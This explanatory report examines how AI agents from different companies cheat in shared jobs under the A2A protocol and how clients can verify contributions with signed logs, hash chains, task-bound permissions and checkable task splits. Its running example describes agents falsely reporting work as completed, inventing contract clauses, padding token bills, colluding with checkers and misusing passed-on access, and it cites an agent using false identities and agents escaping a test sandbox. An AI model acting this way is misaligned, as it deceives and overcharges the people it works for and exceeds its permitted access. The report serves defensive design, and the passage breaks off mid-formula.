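# Collusion, false contribution claims and resource abuse among agents of different organisations, and how to check that contributions are genuine

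## Open collaboration between agents and the ways it is cheated

In open collaboration, AI agents that belong to different companies or people split a job. One agent divides the job and assigns the parts. The others do their parts, report back and usually charge for the work. As with other subcontracting, a participant can report work it never did, secretly agree with another to cheat the rest, or run up costs that somebody else pays.

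An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *client agent* splits a task and hands parts of it to others, and a *worker agent* accepts a part, usually for pay or credit. A *checker* is an agent, person or program that judges whether a worker did its part.

This example is used throughout, and its companies, prices and counts are all invented. Company A needs a report on the risks its suppliers pose, based on 1,200 contracts, and its agent splits the job. B's agent extracts the clauses relevant to risk and passes some of the contracts on to E's agent. C's agent scores the risk using a model named in the agreement, and bills by the token (the small unit of text that language models read and write, and that their providers charge for). D's agent checks what B and C deliver.

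### How one agent hands work to another

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning a step towards its goal, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. A large language model does the planning. Ordinary software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. A program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent by this definition.

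Agents of different owners have to find each other before they can share a job. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each agent registers with a gateway in its own network, and the gateways broadcast what their registered agents can do. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) uses a simpler method, in which each agent's owner publishes a description of the agent at a fixed place on the owner's website. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The same foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects an AI application to tools and data, whereas A2A handles communication between independent agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol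 gets a new home*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of this collaboration happens in practice, despite the announcements. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations and live deployments in several industries. But the foundation hosted the project at the time, and supporting a standard commits a company to far less than letting another firm's agent into its work. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that companies had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents of their own. There is therefore little field experience so far of cheating between different organisations' agents.

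Under A2A, a handover from A to B goes roughly like this.

1. A's agent fetches B's *agent card*, a file with the agent's name, its skills, its address and the ways to log in. B writes the card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1 definitions, labels it a "self-describing manifest". Version 1.0 added signed cards, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes; a signature lets A confirm that nobody has altered the card since its author signed it, and tells A nothing about whether B's agent reads contracts well.
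2. A's agent sends a message with the instructions and the contracts. B's agent may answer with a single message, in which case the exchange leaves no task behind it. For longer work it creates a *task*, and B's server issues the task's identifier.
3. The task moves through a fixed set of states. "Submitted" and "working" are active. "Input required" and "authentication required" are pauses while B's agent waits for something. "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are final. (A ninth, "unspecified", is a placeholder.)
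4. A's agent follows progress by asking at intervals, by keeping a connection open, or by giving an address to which B's server posts updates.
5. B's agent returns its output as one or more *artifacts*, which are files, text or structured data.

The client sees only this exchange. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, under which agents work together from declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans or how their tools work. This lets a supplier sell its agent's work while keeping its methods private. It also means that when B's agent passes 300 contracts to E's, A may never find out, because B is then the client in a second A2A exchange that doesn't involve A.

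### What "completed" means

In A2A, the agent doing the work reports its own task as "completed". Google Cloud's reference defines this state as meaning that a task "has finished successfully", and defines a status update as an event that the agent sends to notify the client. None of the nine states means that the client has accepted the work. A client can send a message, ask for a task's status, subscribe to updates or request cancellation, but the protocol has no operation for recording whether the work was acceptable.

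Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the worker agent reports a task's status and also holds most of the record. It decides which messages stay in the task's history, and clients must not rely on messages for critical information. The list of artifacts is optional, so a reply that marks a task completed but contains no output is still well formed, and one of the specification's sample replies is like this. The protocol defines an error for responses that break its format, but none for a response that is properly formatted and wrong. The security section covers logins, permissions, encryption and rate limits, but has no rule for checking results. The standard fields for a task and its artifacts don't include a signature on the result or a count of tokens used, although the parties can add these through extensions or free-form metadata.

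For example, a small worker program that Ghumare cut down from the project's own sample code reports a task as completed without testing the result. It calls the underlying agent, wraps whatever comes back as an artifact, and then sends the completed status with the text "Done!". This is a demonstration, and a careful supplier would add tests, but those tests would still belong to the supplier and run on the supplier's machine.

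This is deliberate. A messaging standard can't assess the quality of a clause extraction, and the project's guide, *Life of a Task*, leaves it to the client to decide what is acceptable and whether to reject a new version. An older edition, the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, calls the client the "real judge". But the client makes this judgement outside the protocol. A finished task also can't restart, so if A discovers that 40 contracts are missing, its agent has to open a new task for them, and the old one stays "completed" permanently. Any software that releases payment when it receives that status is relying on the worker's own claim that the work is done.

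### What A gives up at each boundary

How much A can do about this depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, writing for Australia's industry department, sort deployments into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

In the first, one organisation governs every agent. If B, C, D and E were departments of A, then A could read their logs, change their instructions, fix the model C uses and shut any of them down. Things still go wrong, mostly through errors that cascade from one agent to the next or behaviour that emerges only when the agents interact, but nobody in the system has a separate financial interest.

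In the second, which they call federated governance, several organisations work under rules negotiated among themselves or set by a go-between such as a marketplace operator. A now governs only its own agent, and it can open B's logs only if the rules allow it. The other owners now have their own interests, and their agents are opaque. In exchange, A gains agreed rules it can invoke and shared infrastructure that no participant has to build alone.

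The third is the open environment, where agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. A also loses the rulebook and the operator. It may not know who is behind an agent, or whether three bidders are one party using several names (Sybil identities). Reid and colleagues make distrust the default here, so A contains and verifies every interaction, using voluntary standards where they help.

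In their account, a company enters a setting by choosing to operate there, whatever its technical skill. In the invented case, a supplier can make part of that choice for the company. A might hire B, C and D through a marketplace with decent rules. If B then finds E on the open internet, B and E have no common rules, and some of A's contracts are passing between them.

It also gets harder to work out who caused what, which Reid and colleagues call attribution. For one agent, this is a matter of keeping records, but along a chain of agents, someone may have to reconstruct events afterwards. If the final report rates a risky supplier as safe, B may have missed a clause, E may have invented one, C may have used a weaker model for scoring, or D may have approved the result without checking it properly. The records needed to find out are on four companies' servers, and each company has a reason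 to produce only those that make it look good.

### Three ways to cheat

A *false contribution claim* is a report that credits an agent with work it did not do, did not finish, or did not do as described. For example, if C scores all 1,200 contracts with a cheaper model than the agreement names, the report is false even though C did some work.

*Collusion* is coordination by some participants on an aim of their own, at the expense of the joint task or of the other participants. Cooperation is harmless in itself, as when B sends E a contract, but it becomes collusion if, say, the two agree to bill A twice for the same pages. The definition refers to conduct and its effects. Reid and colleagues similarly use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying human-like intent in the software.

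*Resource abuse* means using more of another party's computation, tokens, credits or access than the task warrants, or billing that party for more than the task warrants. The clearest example is a padded token bill. Another is a subcontractor using a login meant for one folder to search the rest.

A closely related problem is *free-riding*, which means sharing in the reward for joint work while contributing little or nothing. An agent can free-ride without lying, by keeping quiet, when a group splits the reward equally and nobody asks who did what.

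| Party | Part of the job | How it could cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Extracts clauses | Reads 900 contracts, makes up plausible clauses for the other 300, reports 1,200 | False contribution claim |
| C | Scores risk, bills by token | Uses a cheaper model than the named one | False contribution claim |
| C | Scores risk, bills by token | Has its agent write long reasoning that the score does not need | Resource abuse |
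| D | Checks B and C | Approves everything unread | False contribution claim |
| D, with B | Checks B and C | Approves B's gaps for a cut of B's fee | Collusion |
| E | Takes contracts from B | Uses the access B passed on to copy A's other files | Resource abuse |
| A | Splits the job and pays | Calls sound work defective, uses it, and refuses to pay | None of the three, though it cheats a worker |

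The last row is easy to overlook because readers tend to assume A is the honest party. The protocol lets the client decide whether to accept work, so a client can dishonestly reject it, just as a worker can dishonestly report a task as "completed".

### Cheat, mistake, or an agent acting alone

Suppose D discovers that B's agent never opened 300 of the contracts B reported. B's managers may have set the agent up to skip some contracts and make up their contents, which is ordinary fraud. Or the agent may have found the shortcut itself, because made-up clauses passed whatever test it was working towards, while B's managers believe that it read everything. Or the agent may have malfunctioned. Reid and colleagues note that language models are prone to fabricating answers, losing track of a task over long stretches of text and misstating their confidence, and a run of 1,200 contracts gives these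 errors many chances to occur.

The three cases look identical to A, which receives the same false report and the same artifact in each. A false contribution claim is therefore defined here by the mismatch between report and work, whatever the cause, and A has no reason to pay for 300 unread contracts in any of the three cases. The cause does matter when choosing a penalty. A fine deters a fraudulent manager. It does not deter the agent, whose identity may last no longer than the job (Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not constrain agents), but it gives B's managers a reason to monitor it. When the false report is an honest mistake, a heavy fine mostly drives away careful suppliers who know that their agents sometimes fail.

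Telling deliberate cheating from honest error takes evidence from more than one job. Honest billing errors should sometimes favour the customer, so a supplier whose mistakes always run in its own favour deserves closer scrutiny. Skipped work is weaker evidence of intent, because it saves the worker money whether or not it was deliberate. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it would be with human staff. The same gap in every batch from a human team would suggest a policy, but many agents can run from a single specification, and one flaw in it produces the same gap in all their work without anyone intending it.

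The Gradient framework covers only part of this problem because it excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, as B's dishonest managers do.

### Why an honest agent would be out of pocket

The problem underlying all this is that the buyer can see the output but not the effort behind it. Economists call this hidden effort, or moral hazard, and studied it in human teams long before there were AI agents to hire.

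Suppose three agents share a joint output equally, and each can put in one unit of effort or none. Each unit uses up resources worth 1 to the agent that supplies it and adds 2 to the output. If all three work, the output is 6 and each receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If one agent stops, the output drops to 4 and each receives 1.33. The idle agent keeps all of that, while the other two gain only 0.33 each. Whatever the others do, an agent that works gives up 1 and gets back only 0.67, its third of the 2 it adds, so each does better by shirking. If all three shirk, the output is zero and they are all worse off than if they had all worked.

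No rule that divides the output among the three agents based only on its size, whether equally or not, can ensure that nobody gains by stopping. Each agent's share would have to fall by at least 1 when the output falls from 6 to 4. Those falls would total at least 3, but the output falls by only 2.

Bengt Holmström proved the general result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If effort can vary by degrees, and the members' shares depend only on the joint output and always add up to it, no sharing rule makes the efficient level of effort stable, even for a team of two. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort adds just enough value to justify it. An agent will supply that effort only if it keeps all the value added, and two agents can't both keep all of every extra unit.

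Holmström's solution was to let the shares add up to less than the output. Suppose each of the three agents gets 2 if the output is 6 and nothing otherwise. An agent that stops working now loses 2 to save 1, so all three work. But if the output is only 4, someone outside the team has to keep it, which gives that outsider a reason to collude with an agent. A client in that position could offer one agent 1.50 to sit idle. The agent would have cleared 1 by working, so it accepts. The client ends up with 2.50, where success would have left it nothing, and the two agents who worked get nothing. The scheme is also harsh on honest mistakes, because one agent's mistake leaves all three unpaid.

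A's position is better than the one in the theorem because A receives separate artifacts from B and C and can judge each by itself. Where contributions do blend, rules such as the Shapley value, which averages what a participant adds over every order of joining, are meant to separate them. If A could see effort directly, it could pay 2 for each unit and every agent would work. But A has only reports of effort. If it pays 2 for each reported unit without checking, an agent can earn the 2 by reporting and save the 1 by not working. If A pays for inputs, as it does with C, every extra token earns C more whenever the price is above C's cost, whether or not the token improves the score. Hiring D helps only to the extent that D actually looks, and A can't see D's effort either. B saves money on every contract it skips and can afford to share some of it with D.

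## Splitting the task and agreeing what evidence must be kept

A can't see how much effort B puts in, but A chooses what to ask for, and some requests are much easier to check than others. B can defend almost any answer to a request for "the clauses that matter for risk". But if A asks for every termination clause, copied word for word with its page number, a short program can catch an invented one.

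*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) turns this into a rule called contract-first decomposition. A client agent hands over a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof. The paper is a design proposal from Google DeepMind and reports no experiments.

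### Splitting B's part

The task "Find the clauses relevant to supplier risk" fails the rule because two competent lawyers could disagree about relevance. A can split the task by having B list every clause of six defined kinds, such as termination and liability caps, and A can then decide which of them matter.

The listing needs two different checks. A program can find made-up clauses by comparing each quotation with the contract. Finding missed clauses takes more work, because somebody has to read the contract again, and splitting the task further doesn't help much. A only has the resources for D to reread a random sample, so A stops splitting the task there.

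A planning agent can write the checks while it splits the job. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a planner that breaks a task into a graph of subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and generates functions to check whether each result is correct. This also helps when the agents belong to different companies, because the worker doesn't write the tests for its own work. But a planner that has misunderstood the job will probably write the same misunderstanding into the tests.

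Mathematics offers a clear example of this, because a computer can check a formal proof completely. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes four kinds of agent that translate research-level proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A verifier must accept each piece before it enters the shared project. An agent can still produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a separate reviewer, which cannot edit, compares the formal statements with the original ones. A faces the same risk, because B could deliver a perfect list of six kinds of clause when the real danger was in the renewal terms.

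### Four ways of checking

Tomašev and colleagues sort the available checks into four groups.

Direct inspection means A examines the result itself. It suits output that A can open, has the tools to test, and can judge by fact rather than taste. Code that comes with tests is the standard example, and B's quotations also qualify. This check usually takes the least work, and it doesn't require A to trust anyone else.

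A trusted third party, such as an auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel, checks the work when A lacks the expertise or is not allowed to see the material. Legal judgement mostly needs this kind of check, since Reid and colleagues point out that a qualified practitioner has to assess it. In the example, D is the third party.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the input. It suits fixed computations on confidential data. C might use one to prove that it ran the named model, though a model that ran correctly can still give a bad score. A later section covers the method and its overhead.

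The remaining method is to have several agents judge the same result and reward those who give the majority's answer. It suits complex results that have no mechanical test but on which competent judges would mostly agree, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest it for making checks by language models more robust. However, it rewards judges for predicting each other's answers, which leads them to the truth only if the truth is the easiest answer for them all to converge on. Judges may all misread the result in the same way if they are built on one model, or agree on an answer beforehand if they have the same owner. Each extra judge must also read the full result.

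### The terms for B

The agreement has to specify a check for each thing A is paying for. Tomašev and colleagues also want the agreement to protect the worker as much as the client, with compensation if the client cancels and a way to renegotiate when circumstances change. For B's part of the invented job, the main terms might look like this:

| Term | What A and B agree |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | One record for each of the 1,200 contracts. It gives every clause of the six defined kinds with exact wording and page number, or "none found", or "unreadable, returned to A" |
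| Acceptance test | A's program finds 1,200 records and matches every quotation to its page. D reads 60 contracts, which A draws at random after delivery, and finds no more than three missed clauses |
| Evidence to hand over | For each contract, a signed log entry with the file's fingerprint, the agent that read it, the time and the result. For subcontracted work, the subcontractor's entries and B's signed report on them |
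| Budget | $0.50 per contract, $600 in all. B's agent stops and asks before going over |
| Right to subcontract | Up to 300 contracts, to E only. E opens them in A's document store under its own login and passes nothing on. B answers for E's work as for its own |
| Time for dispute | A has ten working days to reject, and must name the contract and the failed test. After that the work counts as accepted. B has five days to correct or contest, and then a named arbitrator decides. Both keep their logs until the matter closes |

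Without the "unreadable" option, an agent faced with a blurred scan could pass only by inventing clauses. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what a company's agents should do, defines success as a class of acceptable outcomes that includes qualified abstentions and referrals to someone else. A should pay something for a file returned as unreadable, but less than the full $0.50, or B will return every difficult one.

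The ten-day limit protects B by preventing A from using the records for months and then calling them defective. It won't settle an argument about what the words meant. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations even when both use the same message format. They recommend that organisations define such terms in the agreement and specify whose reading is authoritative. A and B would need to decide, for instance, whether a liability cap in an annex counts as a missed clause.

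Software can enforce some of these terms while the work is under way. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a program called the Airlock that isolates an agent from its tools and allows a tool call only with a proof that the call respects the contract. In the paper's travel example, the agent may spend at most 2,000, disclose data only to a consulate and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. The same approach could hold B to $600 and stop its agent sending files to anyone but E. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's code and the tools' descriptions of the world, so the Airlock would not catch a wrong hotel rating. It also could not enforce "no more than three missed clauses", because no tool reports that number.

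A2A has no standard place for any of this. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "verification policy" field on the task, in which the client lists the evidence it will require, the program that will validate each item, and whether the item needs a signature. A worker that can't produce the evidence would have to decline the task before starting. The proposal includes a sample of the field but no working implementation.

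### Making B's claim checkable

At the end of the job, B will report something like "1,200 contracts processed". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. B's report specifies none of these. A usable version would be: "Between 1 and 5 September, B's or E's agent opened every file on A's list and searched it for the six kinds of clause in version 2 of the clause guide. A's document store writes the record of openings, and B and E write the records of searches."

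Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim is easy to contradict. If the store's log is complete and doesn't show contract 417 being opened, the claim is false, regardless of the other 1,199. Supporting it takes evidence for every contract, so a lost log can make it undecidable. In Zhao's example, a company loses an hour of logs during a storage migration. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation for that hour, because the permission missing from the logs may have existed. It would be sensible for A and B to agree in advance who bears the cost of a missing record. A might withhold $0.50 for each contract without one, and allege fraud only when it has positive evidence.

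### Why the records break between companies

Suppose contract 417 has a liability cap, but its record lists none. A's log shows that A sent a task to B and got a record back. B's log shows that B sent a batch of files to E. E's log shows that E sent B a record that included the cap. Someone has to compare all three logs to find out who left out the cap.

Reid and colleagues call the usual outcome a broken attribution chain, because nothing joins one organisation's records to the next. Under A2A, each handover gets its own identifier, so no single task number follows the contract along the chain. The organisations' clocks may disagree, and "processed" may mean "opened" in one log and "checked" in the next. A has no agreement with E, so it has no right to see E's log. Each company can also edit its own log before showing it to anyone, so even three logs that agree would be weak evidence.

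Their remedy combines shared identities, records that each party signs for its own agents' actions, and a log that reveals tampering.

**Shared identities.** Each agent gets a signing key, and anyone in the chain can look up the company behind it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the key separately to the agent's developer, its code, the company operating it and the setting in which it runs. An intruder who took over B's server could then act as B's agent but could not pass off different code as the original. The next section discusses the separate question of whether the company behind a key deserves any trust.

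**Signed entries.** A signature is a value computed from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, suggests that each entry include the agent's identity, a reference to the policy it works under, the action and its parameters, the time, and pointers to the agents before and after it in the chain. An investigator can follow these pointers from A's log to B's and then to E's. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, also requires the human principal and the outcome to be recorded, and it requires receipts for refused actions as well as permitted ones. A will want to know, for example, if E's agent tried to open A's payroll folder and was refused access.

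**A log can reveal tampering** if each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if even one character of the text changes. If B edits an old entry, that entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. B could still rebuild its whole log and sign it again, so another party has to hold a copy of a recent hash, which Zhao calls a checkpoint. B's agent could include its latest hash in each status update to A, since the hash is short and discloses almost nothing about the work.

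*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain across companies. In its protocol, A signs an opening message containing the task, the deadline and the list of agents allowed to work on it. B then sends E a signed message containing the work done, the work remaining and a hash of A's message. E's reply contains a hash of B's message. If B later claims that A asked for five kinds of clause and not six, the altered request won't match the hash in B's signed message. A receiving agent can check just the sender's signature, which is quicker, or every signature back to the start, which also catches tampering earlier in the chain.

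All of this can be done without a blockchain. Zou and colleagues built an earlier system on a blockchain but moved away from the technology because of delays, transaction fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger. InterSAGE has no published performance tests yet.

Laws and colleagues tested their protocol on problems from a benchmark called HiddenBench, using two current language models. They had malicious agents falsify answers, rewrite tasks, pad messages to run up costs and extract private data. An auditor checked the signatures and hashes, and a language model then read the trace for misbehaviour that broke no protocol rule. The audit named the right culprit in 98% of attacks, and the record-keeping added negligible delay. However, the researchers told the auditing model that an attack had taken place and that at most one agent was responsible, so the result doesn't show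 how often the audit would accuse an honest agent after an ordinary job.

### What a signature proves

Suppose B signs the entry "contract 417 read, no liability cap found" without opening the file. The signature is valid and records that B committed to the statement, but, as Reid and colleagues write, signing "does not prove the action happened". The signature is still useful to A because B can't later deny making the report or claim to have reported something else, and an arbitrator can hold B to it.

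Even this depends on B keeping its key safe. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design in which each organisation signs its own log, an agent can't deny a logged action unless someone has stolen the organisation's signing key. A supplier with something to hide may therefore falsely report that its key was stolen.

Omissions are the larger gap. Signatures and hashes protect only the entries that exist, so they cannot reveal an action that B never logged. In an experiment that Zhao cites from *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is about what one would expect, since a hash chain detects only changes made after an entry was written.

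It matters a great deal who signs a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several formats for signed receipts and finds that the company running the agent holds the signing key, as in the first design of a specification called Agent Receipts. A later version adds a second signature from the server that received the agent's request.

A can arrange something similar with its document store, which logs every file that B or E opens under their own logins. A compares this log with B's. A contract that appears only in B's log suggests invented work, and one that appears only in the store's log suggests an omission. The comparison only works if the store is the sole way to get the files, so the terms require E to log in for itself instead of receiving copies from B. The comparison also can't show whether an agent used the contents of a contract it opened.

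### When B vouches for E

A has no contract with E and may have no practical way to monitor it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor E and send A a signed summary of E's performance. A then has to judge whether B is good at checking E. At delivery, A verifies B's own work and then checks that B properly verified E's. Liability follows the contracts, so if E's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from E.

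In the example, B's report might read, "E completed 300 contracts. B reread 15 and found no errors. The cost was $90." A could rely on an outside body that has certified B's monitoring, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, but the certificate covers B's procedure, and B may not have followed it on this job. It would be better for A to ask which 15 contracts B reread and what it found in each. A can then test the report by having D reread a few of them.

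B is still a poor witness to E's work, because its signed report on E is in effect a report on B's own delivery. B collects $150 from A for those 300 contracts and pays E $90, which leaves $60. If rereading a contract costs B $0.40, rereading them all would cost $120, and B would lose $60. If B finds that E's work is bad, it has to do the work again for the same fee. So B has a financial reason to check lightly and another to overlook any problems it finds.

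B may also leave E out altogether. It can sign all 1,200 records itself, so that A sees one supplier with valid signatures. In the protocol from Laws and colleagues, each agent refuses work from anyone not on the client's list, but this doesn't prevent a private arrangement outside the protocol. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. Some of B's reasons could be legitimate, such as the risk that A might go straight to E next time.

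Suppose B rejects a message because E's signature on it is invalid. Either E sent a bad message, or B damaged a good one so that it could accuse E. Laws and colleagues show that an auditor can use the records to narrow the blame to B and E, but can't tell which of them is at fault unless a trusted party observes every exchange. Collusion is a worse problem, because B and E can agree on a false story, sign every step and link every hash correctly, and the chain will pass verification. The security analysis by Laws and colleagues assumes that malicious agents don't collude, so it doesn't cover this case.

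A longer chain adds paperwork but does not necessarily add more checking. If E passed some contracts to another agent and missed that agent's errors, B would see no sign of them if it read only E's signed summary. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points in the chain, which they call liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. This is simpler for A, which can hold B alone liable regardless of who did the work, provided B can pay.

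### What all this costs

Detailed records make confidentiality harder to keep. In the protocol from Laws and colleagues, each agent passes the entire trace to the next one, so E would receive A's original instructions and B's completed work along with its own batch. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* instead stores hashes of what an agent sent to a tool, and an auditor who already holds the original can confirm that it matches. Hashes protect short, guessable text less well, because someone who wants to know which supplier an entry refers to can hash the name of every likely supplier and compare. Li proposes, but does not test, cryptographic methods for disclosing only the relevant entries.

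The contracts are more sensitive than the logs, and A can't take them back once E has them. Reid and colleagues suggest that the parties map in advance which data will cross each boundary, and that agents work on placeholders while separate software holds the real values. A could replace suppliers' names with placeholders before B or E sees any page. If the contracts forbid A from sharing their terms with subcontractors, keeping records doesn't make sharing them permissible.

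Splitting the task more finely can also reduce quality. A liability cap on page 40 may depend on a definition on page 2, or on an amendment in a separate file. If A gives each kind of clause to a different agent, every agent can pass its own test while the combined result is wrong. Giving each agent the whole contract restores the context but exposes more of A's data. Tomašev and colleagues similarly consider tasks that need a lot of background harder to outsource to agents the client barely trusts. A sensible compromise for A is to split by contract and keep each contract together with its amendments, even though smaller pieces would be easier to test.

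Negotiating, writing tests and running them also cost money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a client should skip the whole procedure for tasks below some level of size and risk. On a $600 job, paying D to read 60 contracts may be reasonable. If A had 12 contracts and a $6 budget, it should have its own agent read them.

Tomašev and colleagues say the client should keep splitting a task until everything is verifiable, but this rule is hard to apply to open-ended work. Suppose A wants to know whether a supplier is likely to fail within two years. An agent can collect the accounts, list the lawsuits and calculate debt ratios, and A can check all of these. But A can't test the forecast that combines them until two years have passed. Tomašev and colleagues themselves give open-ended research as an example of a task that needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight, and they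 concede that judges can disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide. A could demand evidence of process, such as the searches made and the sources read, but an agent can run searches and ignore the results. A would do better to buy the checkable pieces and make the forecast itself, or to pay a provider it already trusts and accept that it will judge the result mostly by its own opinion.

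## Checking who the other agents are and what their reputation is worth

Before A's agent sends out 1,200 contracts, A wants to know which company will receive them and whether that company has done similar work well. Signatures can identify the company fairly reliably. A track record is much harder to check because it comes from other customers, some of whom B may have invented.

### From an agent to the company behind it

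A's agent starts with B's agent card, which B can sign under A2A 1.0. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a guide from a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that the signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the web domain it names. This is enough to show that B published the card if A already knows that B owns the domain. Since anyone can buy a domain, an agent that A has just found in a directory could belong to anyone, and A knows only that whoever controls the domain published the card.

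The certificates that secure ordinary websites have the same limit. Zou and colleagues point out that they tie a key to a domain name but do not establish who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment.

AGNTCY's own service links the agent to the system a company already uses to manage its logins, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. It derives an identifier from the agent's registration there and issues an "agent badge", a signed credential that can contain the agent's whole card. A can verify the badge without having dealt with B before. AGNTCY cautions that verification establishes where the badge came from, but A still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. The service also accepts self-issued identities, where B vouches for itself.

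A still has only B's word that it has the skills listed on its card. Zou and colleagues propose that whoever distributes a skill or tool should sign a credential for it, bound to one agent's identifier so that no other agent can present it. B could then no longer advertise a contract-reading tool that it doesn't have. If B does have the tool, A would still not know how many termination clauses it misses.

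### Permission for one job

Once A knows whose agent it is dealing with, it has to decide what that agent may open. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which the agent holds regardless of its task, from authority bound to a single task. With a standing login to A's document store, B's agent could keep opening supplier files until somebody at A remembered to withdraw the login. A task-bound permission would cover reading the 1,200 contracts and expire when the task ended.

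A2A 1.0 supports part of this. It requires a permission check on every operation on a task, so C's agent can't list B's tasks unless it has the right to see them. An agent can also pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches a person who can decide. For example, if E's agent needs a file it has no right to, it asks B's agent, which asks A's.

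The protocol leaves others to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. A request also has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer from ordinary text whether to read a file or delete it. AGNTCY sketches a permission that would supply much of what the protocol leaves out. It would name the person who approved it, the agents acting for that person, the task's identifier, the permitted action, the resource and an expiry time. AGNTCY's software does not issue such permissions yet. It enforces standing rules about which tools an agent may call, and rechecks them at each call.

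AGNTCY supports narrower permissions by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example fits only loosely because those agents exploited an unknown software flaw. Permissions limit what an agent can do through the access it was given, so they help little once it has found another way in.

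*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that start other agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper rather than a standard, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. The draft is outside any IETF publication stream, and the version of 4 September 2026 expires in March 2027.

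Under the draft, a certificate authority signs a template for each agent that sets out its identity, its permissions and whether it may start other agents. If B's agent starts a helper, A's document store can trace the helper's signed history back to a registered template and check that the helper has not gained wider permissions. Work across company boundaries needs an explicit grant that names the granting and receiving companies, the template, the permissions, a lifetime and a limit on how many agents the recipient may start. One company can revoke the grant without the other's consent. If any check fails, the agent gets no access.

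Trujillo leaves agents' behaviour out of scope, so the draft does nothing to show that an authorised agent read contract 417.

### One owner, several names

These checks work best when A deals only with companies it can identify. In an open market, an agent may identify itself only by a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate a thousand keys in a moment, so one party can run as many false identities (Sybils) as it likes.

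Besides posing as rival bidders, B could secretly own D and so check its own work, or post forty favourable reviews of itself under different customer names. Sybil identities also distort votes among checkers and the division of credit, which later sections cover. An agent can run false identities by itself. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that one had used them to press the maintainer of an open-source software project.

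B can also use identities one after another, abandoning each when its record turns bad and registering a new one, which economists call whitewashing. A then sees a newcomer with no history. If A distrusts all newcomers, it penalises honest new suppliers for what the cheats did, but if it gives newcomers normal work, B loses almost nothing from a bad record.

Requiring a registered company behind each agent makes new identities harder to get, though not impossible, because setting up a company takes longer than generating a key and leaves records of its directors and bank accounts.

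### When cheating pays better than a good name

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out how much a reputation restrains an agent that can replace its identity. The agent in the model has an average rating and a depth of record, which is the amount of evidence behind that rating. Both help it get work, and an agent with neither gets no work.

In each period the agent chooses whether to work honestly or cheat. If it works honestly, it collects a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it keeps a share of the value that clients have entrusted to it, then continues with a damaged record or under a new identity, possibly after paying a re-entry cost. The agent values income in the next period at a fixed fraction of the same income today.

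The result is easiest to see when reputation changes very slowly and the agent has put up no deposit. Let *v* be the value entrusted to the agent in each period, *f* the fee as a share of that value, *θ* the share it can steal, and *β* the fraction by which it discounts each later period. Honest work for ever is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*). Cheating brings in *θv* at once, plus *R*, the value of starting again after re-entry costs. The agent cheats when

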